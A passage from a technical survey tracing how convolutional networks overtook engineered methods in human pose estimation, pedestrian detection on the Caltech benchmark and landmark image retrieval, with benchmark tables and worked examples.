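The network takes an image of 220 by 220 pixels, which is too coarse to place a wrist precisely, so DeepPose uses a cascade of three stages. The second stage crops a square around each predicted joint from the original image, and another network estimates the offset from the predicted position to the true one. The third stage repeats this around the corrected joint. To get enough training examples, Toshev and Szegedy simulated errors by shifting the crop 40 times for every joint. With mirror images, this turned 11,000 photographs into 12 million examples. Average PCP over the arms and legs rose from 54% after the first stage to 60% after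 the second and 61% after the third.

Toshev and Szegedy reported that their method clearly outperformed all others on LSP, but their comparison included only the first of Pishchulin's two 2013 systems. Chen and Yuille's figures include the second. All the scores below are strict PCP, and the mean also covers the torso and head.

| System | Upper arms | Forearms | Thighs | Lower legs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
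| Yang and Ramanan, 2011 | 52.5% | 35.9% | 69.5% | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| Pishchulin, second system of 2013 | 61.5% | 44.9% | 78.8% | 73.4% | 69.2% |
| DeepPose | 56% | 38% | 77% | 71% | – |
| Chen and Yuille, no body model | 28.9% | 15.5% | 50.8% | 45.9% | 40.5% |
| Chen and Yuille, fixed springs | 60.7% | 43.0% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Chen and Yuille, full system | 69.2% | 55.4% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 75.0% |

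DeepPose scored below Pishchulin's second system on all four kinds of limb, by about 4 points on average. DeepPose had the advantage of 10,000 extra training images, but it also had the harder task of telling the person's own left from right, while the other systems only had to say which arm was on the left of the picture. Pishchulin's first system of 2013 averages 56% on these limbs in DeepPose's table, which marks its labels as person-centred, and 58% in Chen and Yuille's. The difference in labels may therefore account for only about 2 points, too little to explain the gap.

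On FLIC, with a tolerance of a fifth of the torso's size, DeepPose found 82.0% of wrists, while the best engineered system found 59.1%. With a tolerance of a twentieth, DeepPose found 26.4% of wrists and the engineered system 22.3%, and DeepPose fell slightly behind on elbows. It usually got the pose roughly right but placed the joints imprecisely.

Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014) criticize direct regression in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*. A network that outputs a single position cannot represent two candidates. If a wrist is equally likely to be at pixel 40 or pixel 100, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 70, where there is no wrist.

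### Better part detectors, same skeleton

The systems that pulled ahead in 2014 combined networks with a model of the body. Chen and Yuille kept the tree and exact inference of pictorial structures but made the springs depend on the image. Their network takes a 36-by-36-pixel patch and estimates which joint it shows and roughly where the neighbouring joints lie. A patch showing an elbow, for example, often shows which way the forearm points. They used k-means to group the relative positions of each pair of neighbouring joints into 11 types, each with its own spring. With only one type per pair, the model becomes an ordinary pictorial structure.

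The full system's mean of 75.0% is 5.8 points above Pishchulin's. The ablation in the table shows how much the body model contributed. When the network located every joint separately, it scored 40.5%, far below Yang and Ramanan's system with hand-designed features. Adding fixed springs raised the score by 24.1 points, which still left the learned features behind the best engineered system. Making the springs depend on the image added another 10.4 points.

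In object detection, explicit parts had added only 1.1 points once DeepPyramid DPM used learned features. A likely reason for the difference is the size of each network's input. A 36-pixel patch of skin might belong to a wrist, an ankle or somebody else's arm, and there is no way to tell which without the rest of the body. DeepPose had no body model either, but it took the whole person as input and found 38% of forearms, compared with 15.5% for the patch network alone.

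In *Joint Training of a Convolutional Network and a Graphical Model*, Tompson, Jain and colleagues (2014) used larger windows at several resolutions. For each joint, their network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores for how likely the joint is to be at each position. The training target is a small bump centred on the true position. A heatmap can have two peaks, so when two positions are plausible, the network no longer has to output their midpoint. At FLIC's strictest tolerance, their system found 55.4% of wrists, about twice as many as DeepPose, though some of the lead may come from the larger training set they assembled.

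Their heatmaps still contained anatomically impossible poses, such as a face far from its shoulders. A second network, the spatial model, removes these by letting every joint vote on the position of every other joint:

$\bar{p}_A = \dfrac{1}{Z} \prod_{v} \left( p_{A|v} * p_v + b_{v \to A} \right)$.

$p_v$ is the heatmap for joint $v$, and $p_{A|v}$ is a learned map of where joint $A$ tends to be relative to $v$. The star is a convolution, which spreads each peak in $v$'s heatmap to the places where $A$ should then be. The small constant $b_{v \to A}$ keeps one missed joint from forcing the whole product to zero, and $Z$ scales the result. Suppose the face heatmap gives 0.6 to a lampshade and 0.5 to the real face, and the shoulder term gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.06 and 0.40, so the real face now scores higher.

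Unlike a pictorial structure, this model connects every pair of joints, so exact inference is impossible and the formula gives only an approximation. But backpropagation can pass through the model and train both networks together. On FLIC, the spatial model added 8 to 12 points at wide tolerances, and training the networks together added another 4 to 5. The gain from a body model was smaller than in Chen and Yuille's system, which fits the idea that a body model helps less when the network takes in more of the image, although the two systems were tested on different photographs and with different scores.

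### A much larger gap on MPII

On MPII, the last pictorial-structure systems scored 44.0% (Pishchulin's) and 44.5% (Yang and Ramanan's), according to Tompson and colleagues. *Learning Feature Pyramids for Human Pose Estimation* (2017) lists the Tompson group's first system at 79.6%.

The 35-point lead on MPII looks like a sudden break, but the lead on LSP was less than 6 points. Training data may explain part of the difference. MPII supplies about 28,000 labelled people for training, 28 times as many as the original LSP, and Tompson and colleagues' table doesn't list which images the older systems were trained on. MPII also gives systems the person's approximate size. Without it, Tompson and colleagues' second system scored 66.0% instead of 82.0%, still more than 20 points above the engineered systems. MPII was released in June 2014, the same month as their first system, so it has no earlier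 trend to compare the jump with.

The second system, from November 2014, scored higher partly because it recovered detail that pooling had blurred. It takes features from the network's first two layers around each predicted joint and uses them to correct the joint's position. Scores then hardly changed for about a year. João Carreira and colleagues reached 81.3% in 2015 with a network that repeatedly corrects its own estimates of the joint coordinates. Pishchulin, who had built the leading pictorial structures model, switched to convolutional part detectors and reached 82.4% with a different graphical model.

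### Repeated guesses instead of springs

In early 2016, two systems without any explicit model of the body went well beyond these scores. *Convolutional Pose Machines* (Wei, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2016) used a sequence of up to six networks. The first uses windows of 160 by 160 pixels to produce a heatmap for each joint. The second takes image features and all the heatmaps from the first, and produces new heatmaps. If the first network's heatmaps show the shoulder clearly but two possible elbows, the second can learn to give a higher score to the elbow at a plausible distance from the shoulder. This requires filters that cover enough of the heatmaps to include both joints. The later stages can compare almost any two parts of the body.

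These filters serve the same purpose as springs, but nobody specifies which joints to connect or what shape a spring should have. When Wei and colleagues enlarged the area of the image that the network used for each prediction, accuracy rose until the area was about 250 pixels across, roughly the size of the person in those images, and then levelled off. They also point out that the sequence resembles a fully learned version of mean-field inference, the method that segmentation researchers used with conditional random fields.

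A long sequence of networks is hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every layer, so if each of 20 layers halved it, only about a millionth would reach the first. Wei and colleagues therefore compare the heatmaps with the correct ones after every stage and add up the errors:

$F = \sum_{t} \sum_{p} \sum_{z} \left( b_t^p(z) - b_*^p(z) \right)^2$,

where $b_t^p(z)$ is stage $t$'s score for joint $p$ at position $z$ and $b_*^p(z)$ is the target. This is intermediate supervision. Every layer is now close to an error signal, and every stage has to produce a usable pose for the next one to improve. Without it, the gradients in the early layers were close to zero. Accuracy rose with each stage up to the fifth.

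The design came from the "pose machine" that Varun Ramakrishna and colleagues had built two years earlier. It had the same sequence of stages but used hand-designed features and random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Replacing those components with convolutional networks raised the score on LSP by 30.9 points at the usual tolerance. On MPII, the new version reached 88.5% with LSP's training images added, without pre-training on ImageNet or any other dataset.

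Newell, Yang and Deng (2016), in *Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation*, raised this to 90.9% a few months later. Their basic unit, the hourglass, shrinks a 64-by-64 grid of features to 4 by 4, where a small filter can compare features from the whole image, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections restore the detail at each size. The full network stacks eight hourglasses and applies a training loss to the predictions from each one.

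| System | Year | Explicit body model | PCKh on MPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Ramanan | 2011 | tree of parts | 44.5% |
| Tompson and colleagues, first system | 2014 | learned votes between joints | 79.6% |
| Tompson and colleagues, second system | 2014 | learned votes between joints | 82.0% |
| Carreira and colleagues | 2015 | none | 81.3% |
| Pishchulin and colleagues | 2015 | graphical model | 82.4% |
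| Wei and colleagues | 2016 | none | 88.5% |
| Newell and colleagues | 2016 | none | 90.9% |

Stacking more hourglasses improved the hourglass network's accuracy only slightly. When Newell and colleagues divided about the same number of layers into two, four and eight hourglasses, validation accuracy was 87.4%, 87.8% and 88.1%, respectively. A single hourglass processes the whole person, so it can relate distant joints without a later stage. Later hourglasses did correct some characteristic mistakes, such as swapping left and right or assigning someone another person's joint.

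Hidden joints are a good test of whether the network learned anything about bodies, because it can't find them by appearance. On validation images, it located 93.6% of visible wrists and 61.1% of hidden ones. To find hidden wrists that often, it must use the rest of the pose, as a pictorial structure does. Engineers no longer supplied a model of the body, but the network had apparently learned some of the same useful knowledge.

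### Where body models remained

Progress on MPII slowed after this. The comparison in *Deep High-Resolution Representation Learning for Human Pose Estimation* (2019) lists several later systems that scored between 91.2% and 92.1%. Some brought anatomy back as a training aid. *Adversarial PoseNet* (2017) describes networks that learn to tell real poses from implausible ones and push the pose network towards real ones. It scored 92.1%, compared with 90.6% for a version that lacked these networks and one other change. Direct regression also improved when researchers made it predict bones instead of isolated joints, but the 86.4% reported in *Compositional Human Pose Regression* (2017) was still below the hourglass network's score.

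Research has since moved towards crowded scenes and 3D poses, and many newer systems use transformers. Explicit body models are still common in 3D work, because one photograph can match several 3D poses. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Monocular 2D and 3D Human Pose Estimation*, call SMPL the most widely used detailed model. It describes the surface of a body with 6,890 points, which it computes from ten numbers for the person's shape and the rotations of 23 joints. A network can predict the shape numbers and rotations instead of thousands of points.

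## Pedestrian detection: why engineered features held out

Detectors with engineered features kept pace with convolutional networks on the main pedestrian benchmark well into 2015. In general object detection, R-CNN had already raised the best score on VOC 2012 from 41% to 53% by mid-2014. Pedestrian detection looks like an easier version of the same problem, since there is only one class and pedestrians usually stand upright.

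### Counting missed pedestrians

Dollár, Wojek and colleagues built the Caltech benchmark, described in *Pedestrian Detection*, from about ten hours of video filmed from a car during ordinary driving around Los Angeles. They drew 350,000 boxes around people in 250,000 frames. The boxes show only about 2,300 different people, because each person stays in view for about five seconds. Half of the frames contain nobody.

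The people also appear small, with a median height of 48 pixels. When a car is travelling at 55 kilometres an hour, a person who appears 80 pixels tall is only 1.5 seconds away, while one who appears 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away. A useful detector therefore has to find people while they still appear small. The usual test covers people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, in 4,024 frames.

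As in VOC, a detection counts if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. But Dollár and colleagues measure false alarms per image instead of precision, because the number of false alarms acceptable in a car doesn't depend on how many pedestrians are on the street. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find. The log-average miss rate averages the miss rates at nine false-alarm rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image (0.01, 0.018, 0.032 and so on).

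This average is usually close to the miss rate at one false alarm per ten images. The test frames contain about 1,000 pedestrians, so a detector with a 20% miss rate at that level misses about 200 of them and raises about 400 false alarms.

### Ten channels and thousands of small trees

The strongest engineered detectors descend from the one that Dollár, Tu and colleagues presented in *Integral Channel Features* (2009). This detector converts a photograph into ten channels, which are images with the same layout as the original. Three channels hold colour, one holds the gradient magnitude at each pixel, and each of the other six holds the gradient magnitude for one range of directions.

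A feature is the sum of one channel over a rectangle, such as the strength of near-vertical edges beside a shoulder. To compute these sums quickly, the detector first builds an integral image $S$, which stores at every position the sum of all values above and to the left. The sum over any rectangle is then

$S_{\text{bottom right}} - S_{\text{top right}} - S_{\text{bottom left}} + S_{\text{top left}}$.

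If the four values are 100, 40, 30 and 10, the rectangle's sum is 100 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 40. The calculation takes three operations for a rectangle of any size.

HOG uses a fixed grid of cells. Dollár and colleagues instead generated 30,000 random rectangles and let boosting choose among them. Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one,

$F(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$,

where each $h_t$ is a small decision tree that compares a few rectangle sums with thresholds, and $\alpha_t$ is larger for more accurate trees. After adding a tree, the procedure gives more weight to the training examples that it got wrong, so the next tree concentrates on those. The final detector has 2,000 trees.

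Most background is easy to reject, so a detector learns very little from random patches of road and sky. Hard-negative mining, also called bootstrapping, retrains the detector on background it has misclassified. The researchers trained a first detector with 5,000 random background windows, added 5,000 windows that it had mistaken for people, retrained it, and repeated the search once.

People designed the channels, but training on labelled pedestrians selected which parts of them the detector used, so training influenced the features more than in a SIFT pipeline. For example, boosting often picked rectangles around the head in one colour channel, which suggests that skin colour is a reliable cue. On the INRIA collection of photographs, the detector found 86% of pedestrians at one false alarm per image, compared with 77% for HOG.

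### Three approaches with similar scores

*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 40 detectors on the Caltech benchmark. Deformable part models, deep networks and boosted trees had all reached miss rates of about 37%, with the best boosted trees slightly ahead at 34.6%.

"Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?" attributed most of the decade's progress to better features, found mainly by trial and error, and tested whether recent improvements could be combined. The baseline was SquaresChnFtrs, a tuned channel-feature detector with a miss rate of 34.8%. Added separately, extra filters on the channels reduced this to 31.3%, motion between video frames to 30.3%, and a second detector for pairs of people to 29.4%. Together they reduced it to 22.5%, a gain of 12.3 points, almost the sum of the separate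 gains. Several of the paper's detectors also made many mistakes on their own training images, so more powerful features or classifiers were likely to help further. Pedestrian detection had therefore not reached a plateau like the one on VOC before R-CNN.

Omran and colleagues found "no clear evidence" that deep networks were good at learning features from pedestrian data. Most of the successful networks took edge and colour features as input, or started from filters that already responded to edges. Their layers mainly modelled body parts, occlusion and context. One network from LeCun's group did learn from raw pixels, but it trained on INRIA, which has only 614 images with people, and did poorly on Caltech. Omran and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet reported results with features pre-trained on ImageNet.

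### The lead changes hands

In *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (January 2015), Hosang, Omran and colleagues applied R-CNN with AlexNet to the Caltech pedestrian dataset. They replaced selective search with the SquaresChnFtrs detector, which covers more than 90% of the pedestrians with about three boxes per image. The standard training set uses every thirtieth frame of the video, and the extended set uses every third.

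| AlexNet's training | Standard set | Extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech only | 32.4% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet, then Caltech | 25.9% | 23.3% |

The best earlier network had a miss rate of 37.9%. AlexNet beat it even without ImageNet pretraining, and so did CifarNet, a plain network with about a six-hundredth as many weights as AlexNet, which reached 30.7% on the standard set. The special structures in earlier pedestrian networks were apparently unnecessary.

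AlexNet's 23.3% was slightly better than the 24.8% of LDCF, the best engineered detector using single images, but worse than the 21.9% of an engineered detector that also used motion. Stronger proposals hardly helped. When Hosang and colleagues gave AlexNet the boxes from the two best engineered detectors, it scored about the same as those detectors did alone. They concluded that convolutional networks were promising for pedestrians but that the large improvement on VOC had not recurred in "this more mature field".

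Engineered features then regained the lead among single-image detectors. *Pushing the Limits of Deep CNNs for Pedestrian Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Checkerboards, which applies a set of simple patterned filters to the ten channels, reached 18.5%, or 17.1% with motion. Later in 2015, two systems with deep networks went well below these figures.

| Detector | Year | Features | Miss rate |
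|---|---|---|---|
| LDCF | 2014 | engineered | 24.8% |
| Omran and colleagues' combination | 2014 | engineered, with motion | 22.5% |
| AlexNet in R-CNN | 2015 | network, on engineered proposals | 23.3% |
| Checkerboards | 2015 | engineered | 18.5% |
| Checkerboards with motion | 2015 | engineered | 17.1% |
| DeepParts | 2015 | network, on engineered proposals | 11.9% |
| CompACT-Deep | 2015 | network and engineered | 11.7% |
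| Region proposal network with boosted trees | 2016 | network | 9.6% |

DeepParts, from Yonglong Tian and colleagues, combines 45 networks for different parts of the body. The networks for the head and shoulders can still respond strongly to a person whose legs are behind a parked car. CompACT-Deep, from Zhaowei Cai and colleagues, is a boosted cascade, which rejects most windows using features that are fast to compute and computes slower ones only for the rest. The fast features are engineered channels, and the slowest come from VGG.

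CompACT-Deep missed 36% fewer pedestrians than Checkerboards on this measure. The gap was much narrower on KITTI, a benchmark of German street scenes, where CompACT-Deep reached an average precision of 58.7% and a detector from the same family as Checkerboards reached 56.8%.

*Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes the last system in the table. The system uses boosted trees, like the engineered detectors, but all its features come from VGG.

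### Small people on a coarse grid

Zhang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's region proposal network worked well on pedestrians by itself, with a miss rate of 14.9%. When they passed its boxes to the usual second stage, Fast R-CNN, the miss rate rose to 20.2%.

The small size of the pedestrians largely explains why engineered features held out. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the Caltech frames by half, so a person 50 pixels tall became 75 pixels tall and about 31 wide. VGG's last convolutional layer has one position for every 16 pixels, so that person covers only about 5 by 2 positions. Fast R-CNN then divides this small area into a 7×7 grid in which many cells repeat the same values, while engineered channels keep much finer detail.

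The researchers kept the proposals fixed and varied the second stage. They either took finer features from earlier layers of VGG or computed them with DeepLab's dilated filters.

| Second stage | Spacing of features | Hard-negative mining | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.9% |
| R-CNN on enlarged crops | – | no | 13.1% |
| Fast R-CNN, last layer | 16 pixels | no | 20.2% |
| Fast R-CNN, last layer | 8 pixels | no | 16.2% |
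| Fast R-CNN, last layer | 8 pixels | yes | 14.3% |
| Boosted trees, last layer | 16 pixels | yes | 18.2% |
| Boosted trees, last layer | 8 pixels | yes | 13.7% |
| Boosted trees, fourth group of layers | 8 pixels | yes | 12.6% |
| Boosted trees, third and fourth groups | 4 pixels | yes | 9.6% |

Halving the spacing reduced Fast R-CNN's miss rate by 4.0 points and the boosted trees' by 4.5. The finest features also improved box placement. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the full system's miss rate was 23.5%, compared with 38.1% for CompACT-Deep.

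Coarse features can't explain the whole delay, though. R-CNN enlarges each crop before it enters the network, which largely avoids the problem, but Hosang and colleagues' R-CNN still levelled off at a miss rate near 22%. Using AlexNet was probably a bigger handicap. Hu and colleagues list 16.4% for R-CNN with GoogLeNet, a deeper network, and Zhang and colleagues obtained 13.1% with VGG. These experiments used different proposals, so the backbone may not explain all of the improvement, but a deeper backbone had also helped R-CNN considerably on VOC.

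### Mistaking the background for people

Many errors in general object detection come from confusing one class with another. A pedestrian detector has no other classes, and most of its errors come from mistaking tree trunks, signs and other background for a person. When Hosang and colleagues ignored every false alarm that touched a real pedestrian, miss rates fell by only about 2 points, so poorly placed boxes were a minor problem.

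Hard negatives are particularly useful for pedestrian detection, but the original Fast R-CNN had no procedure for finding them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding one reduced its miss rate from 16.2% to 14.3%. Replacing Fast R-CNN's classifier with boosted trees then lowered it by only another 0.6 points, so the trees themselves mattered little. Hu and colleagues got a similar improvement, from 16.4% to 14.5%, by fine-tuning VGG on the mistakes of an earlier version of their detector.

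The choice of negative training examples can greatly affect a network's accuracy. On validation images, CifarNet had a miss rate of 83.1% when its negatives were random windows, but 37.1% when they were background boxes proposed by SquaresChnFtrs, an engineered detector. Those boxes are hard negatives because the detector had flagged them as possibly containing a person. This is probably one reason networks did well on engineered proposals.

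### Too few pedestrians, or a faster rival?

The standard Caltech training set has 4,250 frames with about 1,600 images of pedestrians, according to *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). This is very little data for a network with AlexNet's 60 million weights. On that set, CifarNet did better than AlexNet when neither was pre-trained.

The extended set has ten times as many frames, though many show the same person a fraction of a second later. Training on it reduced AlexNet's miss rate by 4.9 points without pre-training and 2.6 points with it. A shortage of data clearly limited the networks. But LDCF and Checkerboards also used extended training sets, so more frames helped the engineered detectors too.

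Pre-training on ImageNet lowered AlexNet's miss rate by 6.5 points on the standard set and 4.2 on the extended one. If researchers had obtained AlexNet's 25.9% before mid-2014, it would have beaten the best detector in Omran and colleagues' comparison by almost 9 points, but by January 2015 LDCF had already reached 24.8% with extended training data.

Engineered detectors had been improving through tuning for several years. *Seeking the Strongest* (Benenson, 2013) reports about 40 experiments that revised the design of a single rigid template using only gradient and colour features. The miss rate fell by more than 30% on average compared with HOG and an SVM. Between the 2014 comparison and Checkerboards in 2015, the lowest miss rate for a single-image engineered detector fell from 34.6% to 18.5%, partly because of additional training frames.

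Experiments by Hu and colleagues show how strong the engineered features had become. They trained boosted trees on features from a middle layer of VGG, with no fine-tuning on pedestrians, and got a miss rate of 18.7%, practically the same as Checkerboards' 18.5%. Fine-tuning with hard negatives and a small change to the boosting procedure reduced the miss rate to 13.5%.

The most likely explanation for the delay is therefore that pedestrian researchers were late to try pre-trained networks, and started with a relatively weak one, while engineered detectors were improving quickly. Faster R-CNN then failed to repeat its VOC success on pedestrians because its features were coarse and it lacked hard-negative mining, which delayed the change to systems without engineered features until 2016.

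Engineered features still contained some useful information. Adding channel features and motion to Hu and colleagues' detector reduced its miss rate from 13.5% to 11.1%. The same additions helped less in a larger system that used several layers of VGG, reducing the miss rate from 10.1% to 9.3%. Their best system also used a segmentation network trained on other street scenes, and reached 8.9%.

### Other streets and hidden people

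A good score on Caltech doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. When Omran and colleagues tested SquaresChnFtrs on ETH, another collection of street video, its miss rate was 76.1% after training on Caltech but 56.3% after training on INRIA. INRIA has far fewer images, but they come from more varied places, including beaches and mountains. The ranking of detectors was more stable than their scores, so Omran and colleagues thought that lessons about good designs would carry over between benchmarks.

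The advantage of network features carried over to a different dataset in at least one test. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on INRIA's pedestrians and tested it on ETH, where its miss rate was 30.2%, about 5 points lower than the previous best.

Purely convolutional detectors became standard over the next few years. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2020) lists 45 detectors that use deep networks. All six from 2015 combine a network with another kind of proposal method or classifier, while all twelve from 2019 and 2020 are purely convolutional. Many are based on Faster R-CNN, adapted to pedestrians with changes such as different anchor sizes. Cao and colleagues judged that performance was still far from satisfactory for people with 35% to 80% of the body hidden, whom the usual Caltech test excludes.

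## Image retrieval: why SIFT-based systems held out

Four years after AlexNet, the most accurate system for finding photographs of a particular building still used SIFT. In *instance retrieval*, a user supplies a picture of one church, and the system ranks a collection so that other pictures of the same church come first. Pictures of different churches count as errors, even if the churches look similar.

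The main benchmark, Oxford5k, has 5,062 photographs from Flickr and 55 queries, five for each of 11 Oxford landmarks. Each query marks the building with a box. The score is mean average precision, as in object detection, but computed over ranked photographs instead of ranked boxes. Photographs that show less than a quarter of the building don't affect the score. Because there are only 55 queries, one query can change the score by up to 1.8 points. Holidays, a second benchmark, has 1,491 personal photographs in 500 groups, each showing one scene or object. A third, UKBench, has four photographs of each of 2,550 household objects and similar items. Its score is the average number of correct photographs among the first four results, so the maximum is 4.

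### Describing a photograph with one vector

A bag of visual words records how many descriptors fall nearest to each word, but not where they lie relative to it. VLAD, short for vector of locally aggregated descriptors, keeps some of this information. For each word $c_k$, it adds up the differences between the word and the descriptors $x$ nearest to it:

$v_k = \sum_{x \text{ nearest to } c_k} (x - c_k)$.

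Suppose descriptors have two numbers instead of SIFT's 128, and the vocabulary has two words, (2, 2) and (8, 6). One photograph has the descriptors (3, 2), (3, 4) and (7, 7). The first two are closest to the first word, and their differences from it, (1, 0) and (1, 2), add up to (2, 2). The third differs from the second word by (−1, 1), so the VLAD vector is (2, 2, −1, 1). Another photograph has the descriptors (1, 2), (1, 0) and (9, 5), which give (−2, −2, 1, −1). Both photographs have word counts of 2 and 1, so their bag-of-words vectors are identical, but their VLAD vectors point in opposite directions.

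A Fisher vector replaces the words with overlapping normal distributions. Distribution $k$ has a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$, and descriptor $x_i$ belongs to it with probability $\gamma_{ik}$. For each number in the descriptor, and apart from constant factors, the Fisher vector contains

$\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \dfrac{x_i - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$ and $\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \left[ \dfrac{(x_i - \mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2} - 1 \right]$.

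The first sum is close to VLAD. The second measures how widely the descriptors scatter. If the mean is 5 and the spread is 1, the first sum is 0 for the values 4 and 6, and also for 2 and 8. The second sum is 0 for 4 and 6, but 16 for 2 and 8.

In *A practical guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for image instance retrieval*, Chandrasekhar, Lin and colleagues (2015) shortened each SIFT descriptor to 64 numbers and used 256 distributions, which gives 64 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per photograph. They then took the square root of each number's absolute value and kept its original sign, which limits the influence of repeated structures, such as a row of identical windows.

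### Millions of words and a check on geometry

The most accurate SIFT systems compared local features one by one. Their vocabularies could contain a million or more visual words, so two descriptors that shared a word were likely to describe nearly the same detail.

An inverted index makes the search fast by storing, for every word, a list of the photographs that contain it. If each Oxford5k photograph has 2,000 descriptors, the collection has about 10 million, or 10 per word in a vocabulary of a million. For a query with 2,000 descriptors, the search then reads about 20,000 entries instead of comparing the query with all 10 million descriptors. Rare words also count for more. A word that occurs in $n$ of the collection's $N$ photographs has a weight of $\log(N/n)$. In a collection of 5,000, a word that occurs in 50 photographs has a weight of 4.6, and a word that occurs in half of them has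 a weight of 0.7.

Other systems used medium-sized vocabularies of 10,000 to 200,000 words and added a short binary code to each descriptor, a method called Hamming embedding. Two descriptors match only if they share a word and their codes differ in few positions.

After the first search, many systems checked the geometry of the top results. A common method, RANSAC, proposes a transformation from one photograph to the other, such as a shift and a change of size, and counts how many matching features fit it. If 30 of 40 matches fit, the photographs very probably show the same building, but if only four fit, the matches are probably coincidences. Query expansion then averages the features of the best results and searches again, which can find views that share little with the original query.

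According to Zheng and colleagues, one of these systems reached 74.2% on Oxford5k with 16 million words, and 84.9% with post-processing of this kind.

### Level with short vectors, far behind full systems

By 2014, off-the-shelf network features had caught up with Fisher vectors but not with full SIFT systems. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, AlexNet features scored 43.3% on Oxford5k and 64.2% on Holidays, against 41.8% and 59.5% for a 4,096-dimensional Fisher vector. But on Oxford5k they trailed a full SIFT system of the same period by 31.9 points.

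Even among methods that represent each image as a single vector, the network did only as well as the standard SIFT-based ones. *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval* (Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues, 2014) lists 67.6% for an improved SIFT vector of 8,064 numbers and 43.5% for its own AlexNet features. When the SIFT vector's inventors shortened it to 128 numbers, its score fell to 43.3%. The network features lost almost nothing at that length, so the two were about equal only as very short codes. Short codes matter when searching hundreds of millions of photographs, because the whole collection has to fit in memory.

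Razavian and colleagues claimed superiority only over methods that use little memory. On Oxford5k, they scored 32.2% with a single OverFeat vector for each photograph. They did better by comparing patches. They cut each photograph in the collection into 1, 4, 9 and 16 overlapping square patches, 30 in all, and each query into 14. For each query patch, they found the most similar patch in the collection photograph, then averaged the 14 distances. This raised the score to 55.6%, and further processing of the features raised it to 68.0%. The best SIFT system in the same table, which used a longer description of each photograph, scored 81.7%.

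The network beat that SIFT system on other benchmarks, by 79.5% to 78.2% on Paris6k, a similar set of Paris landmarks, and by 84.3% to 82.2% on Holidays. Razavian and colleagues note that the Oxford buildings look very alike, while the Paris landmarks are more varied. One would expect a network trained to recognise classes to struggle most when instances of a class look alike.

### What class labels leave out

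ImageNet's labels don't distinguish one church from another, so the later layers of a network trained on them tend to lose the details needed to tell two churches apart. Ng, Yang and Davis (2015), in *Exploiting Local Features from Deep Networks for Image Retrieval*, measured this effect by applying VLAD to the outputs of successive layers of GoogLeNet. On Holidays, an intermediate layer scored 82.0% and the last layer 68.5%. The best layers for Oxford and Paris were later than the best layer for Holidays, but still not the last.

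Retrieval benchmarks also provided almost no training data. Oxford5k supplies an image collection and some queries, and Ng and colleagues note that instance retrieval generally has no labelled training images. SIFT systems didn't need labelled images because k-means doesn't use labels.

In *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval*, Babenko and colleagues were the first to fine-tune a network for general instance retrieval. They took the 10,000 most viewed Wikipedia pages about landmarks, searched for each title on Yandex image search and downloaded up to 1,000 results. They checked up to 200 photographs per landmark, excluded searches related to Oxford, and kept 672 landmarks with 213,678 photographs. They then trained AlexNet, starting from its ImageNet weights, to name the landmark in each photograph, a task in which a class is nearly the same thing as an instance.

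| Further training after ImageNet | Oxford5k | Holidays | UKBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 74.9% | 3.43 |
| Landmarks | 54.5% | 79.3% | 3.29 |
| Household objects on a turntable | 39.3% | 75.4% | 3.56 |

Each collection improved retrieval of similar photographs and usually worsened retrieval of others. Retraining on SUN's scene photographs brought no improvement, which Babenko and colleagues attribute to labels that put different places of the same type in one class. The result suggests that the network needed labels for individual places, not just more pictures of places.

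Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared two existing networks of the same design and found that training on scene labels helped slightly. The network trained on 2.4 million photographs labelled by type of scene scored 46% on Oxford5k, while AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, scored 42%. This 4-point gain is much smaller than the 11 points from landmarks, even though the landmark collection had less than a tenth as many photographs as the scene collection.

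### Pooling the network's local features

These early systems shrank each photograph to about 224 by 224 pixels to suit the fully connected layers, and this removed fine detail. Researchers therefore turned to the convolutional layers, which output a grid of local features somewhat like SIFT descriptors computed at regular positions.

Artem Babenko and Victor Lempitsky's SPoC (2015) adds up each filter's responses over the whole grid, giving more weight to the centre, where photographers tend to put the subject. With only 256 numbers per photograph, it scored 58.9% on Oxford5k using the whole query photograph and 53.1% using only the marked building.

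R-MAC, from Giorgos Tolias and colleagues, uses max pooling instead. It keeps each filter's largest response in overlapping regions of several sizes, scales each region's vector to unit length, reduces the influence of features that often occur together, and adds the vectors. It reached 66.9% with 512 numbers per image and a network trained only on ImageNet.

Using VGG instead of AlexNet probably explains only a few points of that gain, since Chandrasekhar and colleagues got 46% from VGG's first fully connected layer and 42% from AlexNet's. Most of the gain must have come from larger images and a better way of combining the local features.

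Replacing only the descriptor and keeping the other engineered stages achieved less. In *Convolutional Patch Representations for Image Retrieval*, Paulin, Mairal and colleagues (2016) used a hand-designed detector to choose patches, a convolutional descriptor trained without labels, and VLAD to combine the results. Their descriptor outperformed SIFT, but the system scored 56.5% on Oxford5k, close to the 55.5% that Razavian and colleagues list for an improved VLAD with ordinary SIFT.

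### SIFT supplies the lessons

The next step was to train networks directly to compare images, as FaceNet had done with faces. This requires pairs of photographs that show the same object. A landmark's name isn't enough to identify such pairs, because two pictures labelled "St Paul's Cathedral" may show its dome and its interior.

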